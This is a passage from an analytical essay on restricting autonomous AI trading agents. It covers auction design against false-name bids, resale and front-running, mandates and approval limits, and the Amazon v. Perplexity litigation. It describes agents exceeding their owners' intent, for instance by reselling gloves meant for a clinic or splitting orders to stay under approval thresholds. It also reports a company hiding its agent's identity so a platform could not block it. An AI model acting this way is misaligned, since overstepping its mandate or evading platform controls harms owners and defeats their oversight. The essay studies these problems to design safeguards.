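The same three units change hands as before, so the total gain is still $15 and the false bid only moves money from buyers to sellers, as in version B of the glove case. But the glove agent bought the boxes, while the false bid represents demand that does not exist. Placing it also requires only a second account, without any stock or a customer.

Yokoo and colleagues designed an auction that removes the profit from such bids without having to detect them. In their threshold-price protocol, the auctioneer fixes a threshold price without using the bids. Buyers who bid at least the threshold qualify, and so do sellers who ask no more than the threshold. With single units, there are three possibilities:

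- If equal numbers of buyers and sellers qualify, they all trade at the threshold.
- If more buyers than sellers qualify, the highest bidders trade. Sellers receive the threshold, and buyers pay the highest bid among the qualifying buyers who miss out.
- If more sellers than buyers qualify, the cheapest sellers trade. Buyers pay the threshold, and sellers receive the lowest ask among the qualifying sellers who miss out.

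The auctioneer keeps any difference between what buyers pay and what sellers receive.

With a threshold of $4.50, the honest bids above produce the same three trades at $4.50. If the third seller adds its false bid of $4.80, four buyers qualify for three units. The three real buyers then pay $4.80 each, but the sellers still receive $4.50, so the third seller gains nothing from the false bid.

A threshold of $6 leaves more room for manipulation, because four sellers then qualify but only three buyers. The three cheapest sellers receive $5 each. The third seller could raise this to $6 by adding a false buyer who bids $6.50, which would make the numbers of qualifying buyers and sellers equal. But the false buyer would then have to buy a unit for $6. The seller would end up with a unit and no money, instead of the $1 profit it would have made by acting honestly.

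This protection can cost some trades. The auctioneer has to choose the threshold without knowing what people will bid, and a poor choice shuts out buyers and sellers who should have traded. With the same honest bids:

| Threshold | Units traded | Each buyer pays | Each seller receives | Auctioneer keeps | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.50 | 3 | $4.50 | $4.50 | $0 | $15 |
| $6.00 | 3 | $6.00 | $5.00 | $3.00 | $15 |
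| $7.50 | 2 | $7.50 | $4.00 | $7.00 | $12 |
| $8.50 | 1 | $8.50 | $3.00 | $5.50 | $7 |

Any threshold from $4 to $7 preserves all three trades. At $7.50 the market loses a fifth of the possible gain, and at $10 nobody trades. In simulations by Yokoo and colleagues, the total gain was close to the efficient level. An auctioneer with a long record of glove prices could probably choose a workable threshold. The choice would be much less reliable for a new product, or in a week when prices double.

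Sakurai and Yokoo (2004), in *A False-name-Proof Double Auction Protocol for Arbitrary Evaluation Values*, point out that the protocol also can handle only traders for whom each further unit is worth less than the one before. It cannot handle a clinic that needs 100 boxes and would get no value from 99. Their generalised protocol accepts all-or-nothing bids, but it requires the auctioneer to absorb any mismatch between supply and demand, up to a fixed limit. In their simulations, the auctioneer absorbed far fewer units than the limit allowed.

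Ha, Zhou and Moon (2007) object in *A secure double auction protocol against false bids* that the threshold-price protocol depends heavily on an honest auctioneer and does not withstand every kind of false bid. The example with a threshold of $4.50 supports their concern about the auctioneer, because the false bid of $4.80 earns the seller nothing but leaves the auctioneer with 90 cents. The auctioneer could therefore also change its role for profit, by posing as a customer and entering such a bid itself.

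### Wash trades and information from another role

In a wash trade, someone sells to themselves, usually through two accounts, to make a market look busier or a price look better established than it is. Two accounts with one owner might pass the same ten boxes of gloves back and forth 100 times at $14. The marketplace's records would then show sales of 1,000 boxes at $14, and a clinic checking them might assume $14 is the going rate.

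A false bid in McAfee's auction influences the pricing formula, and the trader who submits it would prefer not to end up buying anything. A wash trade must be completed, because it misleads people by appearing in the record of trades. A fee on every sale therefore makes wash trades more expensive, but a false bid still costs almost nothing.

An agent can use information from one role in another without misstating anything. Suppose an agent has quotations for gloves from twenty suppliers, the lowest at $8.40, and starts selling gloves at $8.35. The suppliers gave their prices to a potential customer and have helped a competitor. Whether they have a fair complaint depends on what they could reasonably expect. If anyone can get a quotation by asking, the agent has learned little that a rival couldn't have found out. Their complaint is much stronger if they offered special terms in confidence.

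The complaint is strongest when a role lets its holder see other people's orders before they take effect. Aldridge describes such a role on public blockchains, which are shared transaction records that no single institution keeps. A block builder decides which transactions go into the next batch and in what order. Suppose it sees an order to buy 1,000 tokens at up to $10.20 each while the price is still $10. It can put its own purchase at $10 first in the batch, then sell to the customer at $10.20. Traders call this front-running. Aldridge regards the profit that builders make this way as institutionalised front-running.

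A ban on false bids or wash trades would not affect the block builder, since all its orders are real. But a general ban on using what one learned in another role would go too far, because prices become accurate partly through informed people trading on what they know. A better rule would forbid an agent to use information against someone who disclosed it for a different purpose.

### Why agents may need to resell

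Rasmusson and Janson list the freedom to resell among their requirements for open electronic markets. They expected agents to combine simple goods and services into more complex ones, as a travel agent combines flights, hotel rooms and transfers. An agent that does this has to buy some of the parts before it sells the package. It will sometimes buy too many, especially if it trades on several markets at once and wins more auctions than it expected. It loses any surplus it can't resell. They concluded that large systems may need resale even though it creates opportunities for speculation.

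If burst pipes shut a clinic for a month, its 60 spare boxes might be worth $2 each to that clinic and $14 each to another that has run out. A sale at any price between those figures leaves both better off, and together they gain $720. A rule that bars buyers from ever becoming sellers would prevent the $360 transfer in version B, but it would also prevent this gain.

Resale can also settle conflicts better than full cooperation does. Rasmusson and Janson give the example of a guest who has booked a room in a hotel that is now full, and a stranger who says he really wants it. A fully cooperative agent would give him the room. This subsidises the stranger, who never has to bid against anyone, and nobody can be sure that he values the room more than the guest does. If he does, he can pay the guest for it. The guest's agent then becomes a seller for one transaction, and the payment is evidence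 that the change helped both people.

They acknowledged that allowing resale has a drawback. Earlier work by Vulkan and Jennings had shown that simple, honest bidding is the best strategy in a certain kind of auction, but it had assumed that reselling was illegal. Once people can resell, an item's value to a bidder depends on what others will pay for it later, so the bidder has to guess what that will be. A ban on resale would make agents easier to design and auctions easier to analyse. These are real advantages, but they seem small compared with the waste of leaving goods unsold, like the storeroom full of gloves, because nobody may sell them.

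Financial markets provide evidence on a larger scale, because market makers both buy and sell all day. By the late 2000s, according to Aldridge, high-frequency trading firms had taken over this work on most trading venues. Early research found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and made quotes more informative. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, however, when US share prices fell and recovered within minutes, high-frequency traders amplified the fall as willing counterparties disappeared, though they did not start it. But the problem was a shortage of firms willing to both buy and sell, which separating the two roles would have made worse.

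### When it helps not to know which side one is on

Fixed roles also give people a reason to misstate what goods are worth to them. In a negotiation over a box of gloves, the seller benefits from claiming that the box is worth more to it than it really is, and the buyer benefits from claiming that it is worth less. Some sales then fail although both sides would have gained. In 1983 Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no clever set of rules can fully solve this problem. In the version of their theorem that Aldridge gives, one buyer and one seller each know their own value for an item but not the other's. If the values are independent and their possible ranges overlap, no trading rule can have all four of these properties:

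- **efficiency**: the item always ends up with whoever values it more;
- **truthfulness**: neither party can expect to gain by misstating its value;
- **voluntary participation**: neither party expects to lose by taking part;
- **budget balance**: nobody outside the trade has to put in money.

The loss can be substantial. Suppose a buyer and a seller each value a box at an amount equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20. They submit sealed offers, and if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two. In the best equilibrium, they trade only if the buyer values the box at least $5 more than the seller does. They obtain about 84 per cent of the gains they would get with perfect information, and no rule without an outside subsidy does better on average.

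With many traders, the designer can choose which property to sacrifice and often give up very little. McAfee's auction gives up some efficiency, but loses at most one trade, the least valuable one. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule gives up budget balance and keeps the other three properties. With the eight bids and asks used above, it would charge three buyers $4 each and pay three sellers $5 each, and the marketplace would have to cover the $3 shortfall. In *Neural Double Auction Mechanism*, Suehara, Takeuchi and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to look for a compromise in small auctions. Its rules ran a smaller deficit than Vickrey–Clarke–Groves and achieved larger gains from trade than McAfee's auction, while leaving traders little reason to lie. All of these rules take the lists of buyers and sellers as given.

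In 1987 Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer studied people who do not yet know whether they will buy or sell. Suppose two partners want one of them to take over their firm. Each partner's value for the whole firm is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, in millions of dollars, and only that partner knows it. The first partner owns a share r and the second the rest.

If the firm always goes to the partner who values it more, its average value to its owner is 2/3. Under the existing shares, the average is 1/2. The takeover therefore creates an average gain of 1/6. The rules have to give both partners enough of that gain to make them honest and willing to take part.

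A partner with value v would get the whole firm with probability v, because that is the chance that the other's value is lower. The first partner already has the share r. If v is above r, the partner expects on balance to buy, and if v is below r, to sell. At v = r the two cancel out, and this is where the partner has least to gain. For honesty to pay at every value, the partner's expected gain must be at least (v − r)²/2. Averaging this over all values of v, doing the same for the second partner and adding the results gives the amount that the rules must hand out:

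required gain = 1/3 − r(1 − r)

An efficient takeover is possible if the partners require no more than the available 1/6. This means that r(1 − r) must be at least 1/6, which holds for shares between about 0.21 and 0.79. With equal shares, the partners require only 1/12, half of what is available. If one of them owns the whole firm, they require 1/3, twice what is available. That case is a sale between a seller and a buyer, where Myerson and Satterthwaite had proved that efficiency is impossible.

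Uncertainty about roles discourages lying because a lie can backfire. Suppose an agent holds 50 boxes of gloves, each worth $11 to it, and has to name one figure before it knows the market price. It will buy if the price is below that figure and sell if it is above. If the agent claims $13 in the hope of selling at a higher price, and the market settles at $12, it has to buy boxes for $1 more than they are worth to it. If it claims $9 and the market settles at $10, it has to sell boxes for $1 less than they are worth to it.

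This is the most interesting argument for flexible roles, but it does not cover the glove agent, which chose its role after seeing the prices. The agent bought at $8 and sold at $14 without being committed to anything by a single figure. Its owner also had no gloves at the start, so it could not have passed for a likely seller. The partnership result supports markets in which each agent commits in advance to buy below one price and sell above another, but it gives little support for letting an agent change sides at any time.

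Rasmusson and Janson report a similar pattern in auctions where each agent submits its whole schedule of supply and demand and the auctioneer computes a price that balances them. If the market clears only once, agents have little room to speculate. If it clears several times, they can gain by timing their bids. Being able to wait and see appears to matter more than being allowed to buy and sell.

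### What trading agents have done in experiments

Very simple programs can trade well under suitable rules. Aldridge describes a 1993 study in which Gode and Sunder let "zero-intelligence" traders bid at random in a double auction. The market came close to the efficiency that human traders achieve only when the rules forbade the programs to trade at a loss. In the glove case, such a rule would have stopped version A if the platform or the owner had counted the boxes at their replacement cost, but it would have allowed version B. Because random bidders never look for ways around a rule, the study cannot show how well the rule would work against a program that does.

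Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested more capable agents in a simulated market that they built at Microsoft. Language-model agents represented customers on one side and restaurants or contractors on the other. The smaller markets had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger ones had 100 and 300. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking or live music. Its agent had to find a business that offered all of them, at the lowest price. The researchers measured its success as

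utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it did not, and value is twice the average price of the items. For a meal with an average price of $12, an agent that paid $10 scored 14 if the restaurant had the required parking and −10 if it hadn't.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, some models came very close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. In the larger restaurant market, going from three results to 100 lowered the customers' total utility by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. All of them strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so replying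 quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

These results strengthen the premise about detection. If the second clinic in the glove case also used an agent that took the first adequate offer, a reseller that answered quickly could sell it gloves at $14 even while another supplier still had some at $8. A change of role that would be unprofitable if buyers compared offers can therefore pay well when the buyers are agents that don't. However, the data were synthetic, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may compare offers more carefully.

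The experiment cannot show whether agents would change roles for profit, because the market did not let them. Customer agents could search and pay, and only business agents could make proposals. Bansal and colleagues also mainly measured what customers gained, which suits their question but would not be enough for this one. A test of the argument for restriction would have to let agents both buy and sell, and keep separate accounts for the agent, its owner and everyone it trades with.

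One failure they observed bears on the choice between a general ban and a narrower one. A smaller model, Qwen3-14b, sometimes bought far too much without apparent criteria, and sometimes generated criticism of its own wrong actions while carrying them out. An owner whose agent has bought 160 boxes of gloves by mistake has good reason to want 60 of them sold, but a rule that no buyer may ever sell would force the owner to keep and pay for the surplus.

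## Ways of restricting an agent, and who may impose them

A marketplace that wants to stop the glove agent from reselling can make resale impossible or discourage it with penalties. Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2013), in *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems*, call the first approach regimentation and the second enforcement. Under enforcement, an agent can still choose to break the rule, but it may be penalized if it does.

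### One rule imposed in two ways

A marketplace can either regiment or enforce the rule "a buyer may not resell here". To regiment it, the marketplace records what each account has bought, and its software rejects any offer from that account to sell the same product. The glove agent can still write the offer, but no other clinic sees it. To enforce the rule, the marketplace publishes the offer, compares sales with earlier purchases once a week and fines the accounts that resold.

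Regimentation prevents the harm, whereas the weekly check comes after the second clinic has paid $14 a box. But regimentation needs a rule that software can apply without judgement, and "the same product" is hard to define that way. If the software treats all gloves as one product, it stops a clinic that buys small gloves from selling its old stock of large ones. If it compares product codes, the agent can list its boxes under another code. A person reviewing the week's sales could probably tell these cases apart. Neither approach works against an owner with an unnoticed second account.

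The fine needed to deter resale depends on how often the marketplace detects it. In version B of the glove case, the agent gains $360. If the marketplace detects one resale in four, and the agent keeps its profit either way, the fine has to exceed $1,440 before resale stops paying on average. The fine must also count in the agent's objective. If the marketplace charges the owner's bank account and the agent's measure of profit excludes the fine, the agent will keep reselling until the owner notices.

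Some rules need little policing because each agent benefits from following them as long as the others do. Derakhshan and colleagues give the example of driving on the left. They contrast such coordination norms with substantive norms, which forbid actions that benefit the agent and harm others. The ban on resale is a substantive norm, so the marketplace cannot rely on self-interest to make agents obey it.

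### Why a designer may leave a breach possible

Although an operator writes its own software, it may leave some forbidden behavior possible. One reason is that it can disable an action but cannot make an agent perform one. For example, a marketplace can switch off selling for an account, but it cannot force the agent behind that account to pay a bill, even if paying is the only action left open to it.

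Another reason is that rules conflict. Suppose the marketplace forbids resale but also requires members to pass on medical stock before it expires. A clinic with too many gloves must then break one of the rules. Derakhshan and colleagues point out that a designer may be unable to settle every conflict in advance, or may prefer to let the agents decide case by case.

Breaking a norm can be the better act even without a conflict. Derakhshan and colleagues give the example of a landslip that blocks the left side of a British road, which a careful driver passes on the right. A car that physically could not cross the centre line would have to wait until someone cleared the road. They conclude that an autonomous rational agent must be free to violate norms. That conclusion is too strong for an agent that judges exceptions by its local profit, since it may treat every $6 margin as a good reason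 to break a rule. The freedom is useful only if the agent, or someone it consults, can recognise when there is a good reason.

The choice of penalty can affect how strictly an agent is restricted. Derakhshan and colleagues distinguish sanctions that deter a breach from those that repair its effects, such as a library fine. The fine compensates the library for a late return, and if nobody else wants the book, the library may prefer the money to having the book back on time.

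A resale charge could work in the same way. Suppose the marketplace charges $6 for each box a buyer resells and passes the money to the clinic that buys the resold box. An agent that paid $8 and sells at $14 makes nothing. The clinic with burst pipes, whose spare boxes are worth only $2 each to it, still receives $8 a box after the charge and has good reason to sell. Expulsion from the marketplace would probably deter them both. However, the charge works only while the marketplace estimates the speculator's margin roughly correctly. If gloves rise to $20, a speculator who paid $8 still makes $6 a box after the charge.

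### Social laws

In 1995 the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a way to design restrictions before any agent starts to act. Their social law is a list of pairs, each consisting of an action and a condition, and no agent may take the action in a state that meets the condition. The designer also lists the focal states, which are the situations that agents must be able to reach. A law is useful if it passes this test:

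*for every agent and any two of its focal states s and t, some plan takes the agent from s to t using only permitted actions, whatever the other agents do within the law.*

To illustrate the test, suppose two delivery robots start on different squares of a four-square corridor that runs round a pillar. At each step a robot can move clockwise, move anticlockwise or stand still, and every square is a focal state. Without a law, neither robot has a safe plan, because the other may come towards it. A ban on anticlockwise moves isn't enough, because a robot that stands still can block the other for ever. If the law also bans standing still, both robots circle in step, never collide and reach any square within three moves. A law that allowed only standing still would also prevent collisions, but it would fail the test because neither robot could move.

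The useful law still makes some trips longer, since a robot now needs three moves to reach the square just behind it. Shoham and Tennenholtz studied the same problem on larger grids, where a simple law sends every robot round one loop through all the squares. Under this law, a robot on a ten-by-ten grid might need 99 moves to reach a neighbouring square. They then designed traffic laws with much shorter detours.

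Shoham and Tennenholtz also proved that deciding whether a useful law exists is NP-complete in the number of states. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. If a system has 40 combinations of state and action, and a law may allow or ban each of them, there are about 1.1 trillion possible laws, and each additional combination doubles that number. Shoham and Tennenholtz identified special cases that are much easier, and a designer who starts from a sensible proposal doesn't need to search through all the alternatives.

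Whether the ban on resale passes the test depends more on the list of focal states than on the computation. The ban passes if the only focal state is "the clinic has the gloves it ordered", but fails if the list also includes "the clinic has got rid of stock it cannot use", because the clinic with burst pipes has no permitted way to reach that state. The designer of a closed system can find out what its agents need, but the operator of an open system has to guess, and its law may block a legitimate purpose that the operator never thought of.

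### Electronic institutions

A social law restricts single actions. An electronic institution, through its scenes and the transitions between them, also controls the order in which things happen. In existing versions, according to Derakhshan and colleagues, internal agents called governors filter whatever outside agents try to do. On the glove marketplace, this could work as follows:

1. The clinic's agent enters the registration scene, and the institution assigns it a governor and the buyer role.
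2. In the ordering scene, the agent sends "100 boxes at $8". The governor checks that a buyer may send this message at this point, and passes it on.
3. A supplier accepts. The governor records that the agent now owes $800, and keeps the exit closed until the agent has paid.
4. The agent asks to enter the selling scene. The governor looks up its purchases and refuses.
5. The agent sends an offer to sell anyway. The governor discards it, because a buyer in the ordering scene has no such message.

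This method suits open systems because none of its steps requires the governor to know how the agent works internally. But the governor controls only what passes through the institution, so it cannot stop the agent from selling the boxes by email. At step 3 it can make things harder for the agent, but the supplier remains unpaid unless the institution took a deposit.

This kind of filtering is regimentation and has the drawbacks already described. Derakhshan and colleagues wanted a system that could also assign rules while it runs, so they proposed that it keep a store of conditional rules, separate from its agents, and apply each rule when a given event occurs. For instance, an order for more than 100 boxes in a day could trigger a 30-day ban on selling gloves, with a penalty for breaking it. An ordinary buyer would never come under the ban. A designer could get much the same result with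 many narrow roles, or with a few broad ones that have many conditions attached.

### Mandates and the limit that changed

An owner can restrict an agent with a mandate, which is a record of what the owner has authorised that other parties can check. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025, a mandate is a cryptographically signed digital document, so a merchant can confirm who issued it and that nobody has altered it. An owner who is present signs the finished basket, while one who will be absent signs an intent mandate beforehand. The intent mandate describes what the agent may buy and until when, and can require the agent to return to the owner for confirmation. In the same month, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol, under which an agent can receive a payment token that works for one seller, up to a set amount and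 for a limited time.

A full mandate for the glove agent might contain these terms:

- **goods**: gloves, at most 100 boxes;
- **spending**: at most $10 a box and $1,000 in total;
- **role**: buyer only;
- **expiry**: Friday at 5 p.m.;
- **confirmation**: required for any substitute product.

The terms restrict different things. In version B the agent spends $1,280 on 160 boxes, which breaks the spending limit. With the spending limit alone, it could still buy 125 boxes and resell 25 of them, but the limit on quantity prevents this. In version A the agent buys exactly 100 boxes for $800 and complies with every term about buying, so only the restriction to the buyer role prevents the later sale. A payment company that checks outgoing money would not catch the sale, because a sale brings money in. The marketplace would have to read the mandate before it let the agent register as a seller.

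Mandates can also change while the agent is at work. Suppose a firm gives its procurement agent a limit of $20,000. At nine the agent reads the limit, finds that a planned order of $15,000 is within it, and begins to negotiate. At eleven the firm cuts the limit to $10,000. At noon the agent places the order, which is now $5,000 over the limit. The agent's check was correct at nine, but the limit changed before it acted. Programmers call this a gap between time of check and time of use, and it can affect any agent, however careful. Contract law determines whether the firm must honour the order.

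It is safer for the payment service to hold the limit and to compare, approve and deduct in one step that nothing can interrupt. Checking again immediately before paying only shortens the gap between the check and the payment. The single step also stops an agent from exceeding a $10,000 limit by placing two orders of $8,000 at the same moment. Two separate checks would approve both orders, because each is below the limit.

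A signed document complicates the problem because the old mandate for $20,000 still has a valid signature after the firm issues a new one. A merchant who checks only the signature will accept the old mandate, so the merchant must also check whether the firm has withdrawn it. Short expiry times reduce the danger, but an agent that negotiates for three days on one-hour mandates needs 72 of them.

### Who may set the restriction

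The owner has the simplest claim to restrict an agent, because the errand and the money are the owner's, but the means of restricting it are less simple. Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency* separates what an agent could do with its built-in capabilities, what it can do with its tools and access, and what it is permitted to do. An instruction such as "do not sell anything" affects only permission, and an agent that runs on a language model may misread or lose track of it. The owner can regiment the rule without the marketplace's help by never giving the agent the login for a seller's account.

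Designers restrict agents through default settings, such as whether the agent asks before it pays. Defaults matter because many owners never change them. Companies that supply other parts of the infrastructure can also set defaults. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* describes one set by Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. Since 15 September 2026, new sites on Cloudflare have by default blocked agents from pages that carry advertising. Site owners can change the setting, so the decision is formally theirs, but Cloudflare in effect makes it for owners who never check the setting.

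A platform restricts agents through its terms of entry. eBay's user agreement, for example, forbids agents to place orders without human review, according to The Paypers' *eBay limits third-party AI agent access*. Target lets agents browse in some cases, and Shopify has opened a catalogue of a billion listings to them. The same article gives a good reason for such terms. On The RealReal, a site for second-hand designer goods, people could use Meta's assistant Muse to hold an item by repeatedly adding it to their cart. An agent doesn't tire of this as a person would, so it can keep an item from other buyers for days.

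Derakhshan and colleagues treat the norms of an open system as voluntary, since an agent that dislikes them can stay away or leave. This is a fair justification for the norms of a small marketplace with several rivals, but a weaker one if most of the suppliers a clinic needs sell in only one place. States differ from the other three because their laws apply to people who never agreed to them and their courts can order a party to stop.

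### Amazon v. Perplexity

A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity has tested what a platform can do to keep out an agent whose owner wants to use it there. In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for the next step. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to access the Amazon store. Perplexity chose not to use the line of text that would have identified the Assistant to the site as an agent and allowed Amazon to block it.

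Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its Assistant out while the case continued. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026) summarised the reasoning that an agent may break the law by entering an account on a site that prohibits agents, even if the account's user gave it permission.

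The Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The law punishes whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The court held that the Assistant is a tool and that, on the facts before it, the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers with it. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent instructions but never accessed Amazon's. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for helping with the access. They limited the decision to these laws and this evidence, and did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds.

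The Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote to its decision that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with users. So although Amazon was unlikely to get help from the federal or Californian hacking law, it could go on blocking agents and holding its customers to their agreements. But these remedies affect Amazon's own customers, whom it presumably does not want to lose.

Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint and blocked Muse as well. Both moves relied on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Muse users who tried to shop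 saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to.

Part of the amended case has survived. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had removed parts of the complaint but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet finally decided whether Amazon may keep the Assistant out.

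### Protecting customers or protecting sales

Perplexity's main charge is that Amazon excludes agents to protect its own business. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes the company as saying that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with". There is some support for the charge. Amazon has its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other brands' websites, and one of Amazon's complaints about Muse was that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. Jolyen's *Amazon and Meta Reportedly Discuss Muse AI Shopping Integration* relays a Fortune report of late November that Amazon and Meta were negotiating Muse's return, with advertising among the unresolved issues.

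Amazon replies that a company that shops in other firms' stores should do so openly and accept a refusal, as it says food delivery apps do with restaurants. It also objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords. In the Perplexity case, the appeals court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. The court was also unsure how far users would hold the Assistant responsible for a worse shopping experience, since they had chosen to use it.

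A platform can have both a good reason and a selfish one for the same rule, so its motive is weak evidence of whether the rule is justified. Two more useful tests are whether a narrower rule would meet the stated concern and whether the platform's own agent has to follow the same rule. A total ban needs a reason that applies to every outside agent. If Amazon's concern is anonymity, for example, it could admit agents that identify themselves, and a site concerned about agents holding items in carts can limit how long anyone may do so.

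An agent that identifies itself is easy to help and equally easy to exclude, so its designer has little reason to disclose it to a platform that admits no agents. The platform's operator then sees only disguised agents, which confirms its suspicion of them all. An operator that wants agents to identify themselves probably has to admit those that do, on some terms.

### How much restriction delegation can bear

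Every confirmation reduces the time an agent saves its owner. If the owner must approve each of 200 purchases a month, the agent does little more than fill in forms. Blocks by platforms have a similar effect, and some are accidental. Engadget reports that tests to check whether visitors are human stopped Muse at Walmart, although Walmart is one of its partners.

This objection applies to indiscriminate restriction, and it is much weaker if the owner restricts only the dangerous steps. Donnat divides an agent's autonomy into eight functions, from perceiving and planning to carrying out actions and learning. An agent may search freely but need approval to pay. If ten of the 200 purchases account for most of the money, the owner can approve those ten and the agent still handles 95 per cent of the purchases alone. The owner should also cap the monthly total, because an agent that needs approval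 above $500 can otherwise split a $1,200 order into three smaller ones.

Even a small restriction can make an agent unusable for some tasks. An agent bidding in a two-second auction cannot wait for a person's approval, so its owner must either give it a fixed limit or not use an agent. eBay's rule on human review allows an agent to find a watch and prepare the order, but not to buy a rare one while its owner is asleep.

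### Does a restriction wrong anyone?

On one view, an agent's autonomy matters only as part of its owner's freedom. If a marketplace turns away the clinic's agent, any complaint is the clinic's rather than the agent's. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning fits this view, since the court called the Assistant a tool and counted the loss of consumer choice against the order that had kept it out. But the clinic's freedom to send an agent shopping does not include a right to use someone else's marketplace on whatever terms the clinic likes. A restriction can also serve the owner's freedom. In version A, blocking the sale would have held the agent to what the clinic actually chose.

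Other views could give the agent's autonomy weight of its own. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that many theories of mind, combined with leading theories of wellbeing, imply that some existing AI systems can fare well or badly. If an agent has desires in the relevant sense, frustrating them might be bad for it. This is controversial, and much more argument would be needed to establish a right to change roles. Human employees have desires and moral autonomy, yet a firm does not wrong them by separating their duties. Designers can also choose what an agent wants and copy it a thousand times. If each copy's wish to sell gloves counted against a marketplace's rules, a designer could gain influence over the rules by making copies.

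### Institutions for an economy of agents

Most of the restrictions so far apply to one agent or one marketplace. Tomašev and colleagues, who sorted agent economies by how far they affect the outside world, also discussed how people might steer a whole economy. Their 2025 suggestions included auctions that give agents a fair chance at scarce resources, and "mission economies", in which agents coordinate on a shared public goal.

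Donnat turns their idea of permeability into six gates between the human economy and the agent economy: legal standing, finance, digital services, the physical world, scarce inputs such as computing power and energy, and the labour market. Whoever controls a gate can open it, close it or open it only to agents with certain verified properties. A bank might give a small account to an agent that pays without approval and a larger one to an agent that only drafts payments. Donnat stresses that the gates interact, since an agent with free access to finance is a bigger risk if it can also earn money and spend it on computing power. The proposal is an untested design framework, and no single body controls all six gates. Donnat expects competition to push firms towards more autonomous agents and easier access, even if none of them wants the combined result.

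Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, start from who is able to act. They distinguish three settings:

- under **singular governance**, one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them;
- under **federated governance**, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules;
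- in **open environments**, agents meet on public infrastructure that no central authority governs.

A control that works in one setting may be unavailable in another. A firm can switch off all the agents in its own warehouse, but on a shared marketplace it can switch off only its own and needs the other members' agreement to do more. On the open internet, it may not know whose agent it is dealing with. Reid and colleagues find that no existing actor is responsible for some of the resulting risks. The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity is partly about which setting they are in. Amazon regards its store as a place with conditions of entry, while Perplexity compares the Assistant to an ordinary browser.

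Conditional gates also face the procurement agent's problem on a larger scale. A bank may verify that an agent asks before every payment, and the next day the agent's designer may release an update that stops it from asking. Unless the bank checks again, or the designer has a duty to report such changes, the bank will keep admitting an agent that no longer meets its condition.

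## Whether a software agent can itself be morally responsible

When a restriction fails and an agent does harm, the fact that no person decided on the harm does not by itself show that the agent is to blame. A falling roof tile can hurt someone without anyone having decided on it, and nobody blames the tile. In version A of the glove case, nobody at the clinic or at the firms that built the agent decided to sell the 60 boxes. The agent may seem the obvious one to blame because it found the buyer, set the price and made the offer.

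### The usual conditions, applied to the glove agent

Most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. People are responsible for an outcome only if they contributed to it and had some control over it, could have known and considered the consequences, and were free to choose what to do. Many philosophers understand this freedom as a capacity to respond to reasons, which someone could have even if everything they do has earlier causes.

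The glove agent clearly contributed to the outcome in version A, because the owner would have kept its gloves if the agent had not offered them for sale. This condition is easy to meet, since even a faulty set of scales can cause a shopkeeper to overcharge.

The agent also had some control. It compared selling the boxes with keeping them, and would have kept them if nobody had offered more than $8. Stahl, in *Responsible computers?*, objects that hardware and software determine what a computer does, so it has no freedom of will or action. But he also notes that philosophers disagree deeply about whether humans have such freedom. If determinism rules out control, it may excuse people too, so this objection gives little reason to treat agents differently from people.

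Knowledge is harder to assess. The agent's records included the order for 100 boxes and the $15 price of replacements, and a human buyer with the same records would have no excuse. An agent that runs on a language model can usually write, when asked, that the sale will leave its owner short, but this doesn't establish that it understands the fact. In the simulated market that Bansal and colleagues built, a small model criticised its own wrong actions while carrying them out, so what an agent writes about an action may have little influence on whether it takes that action.

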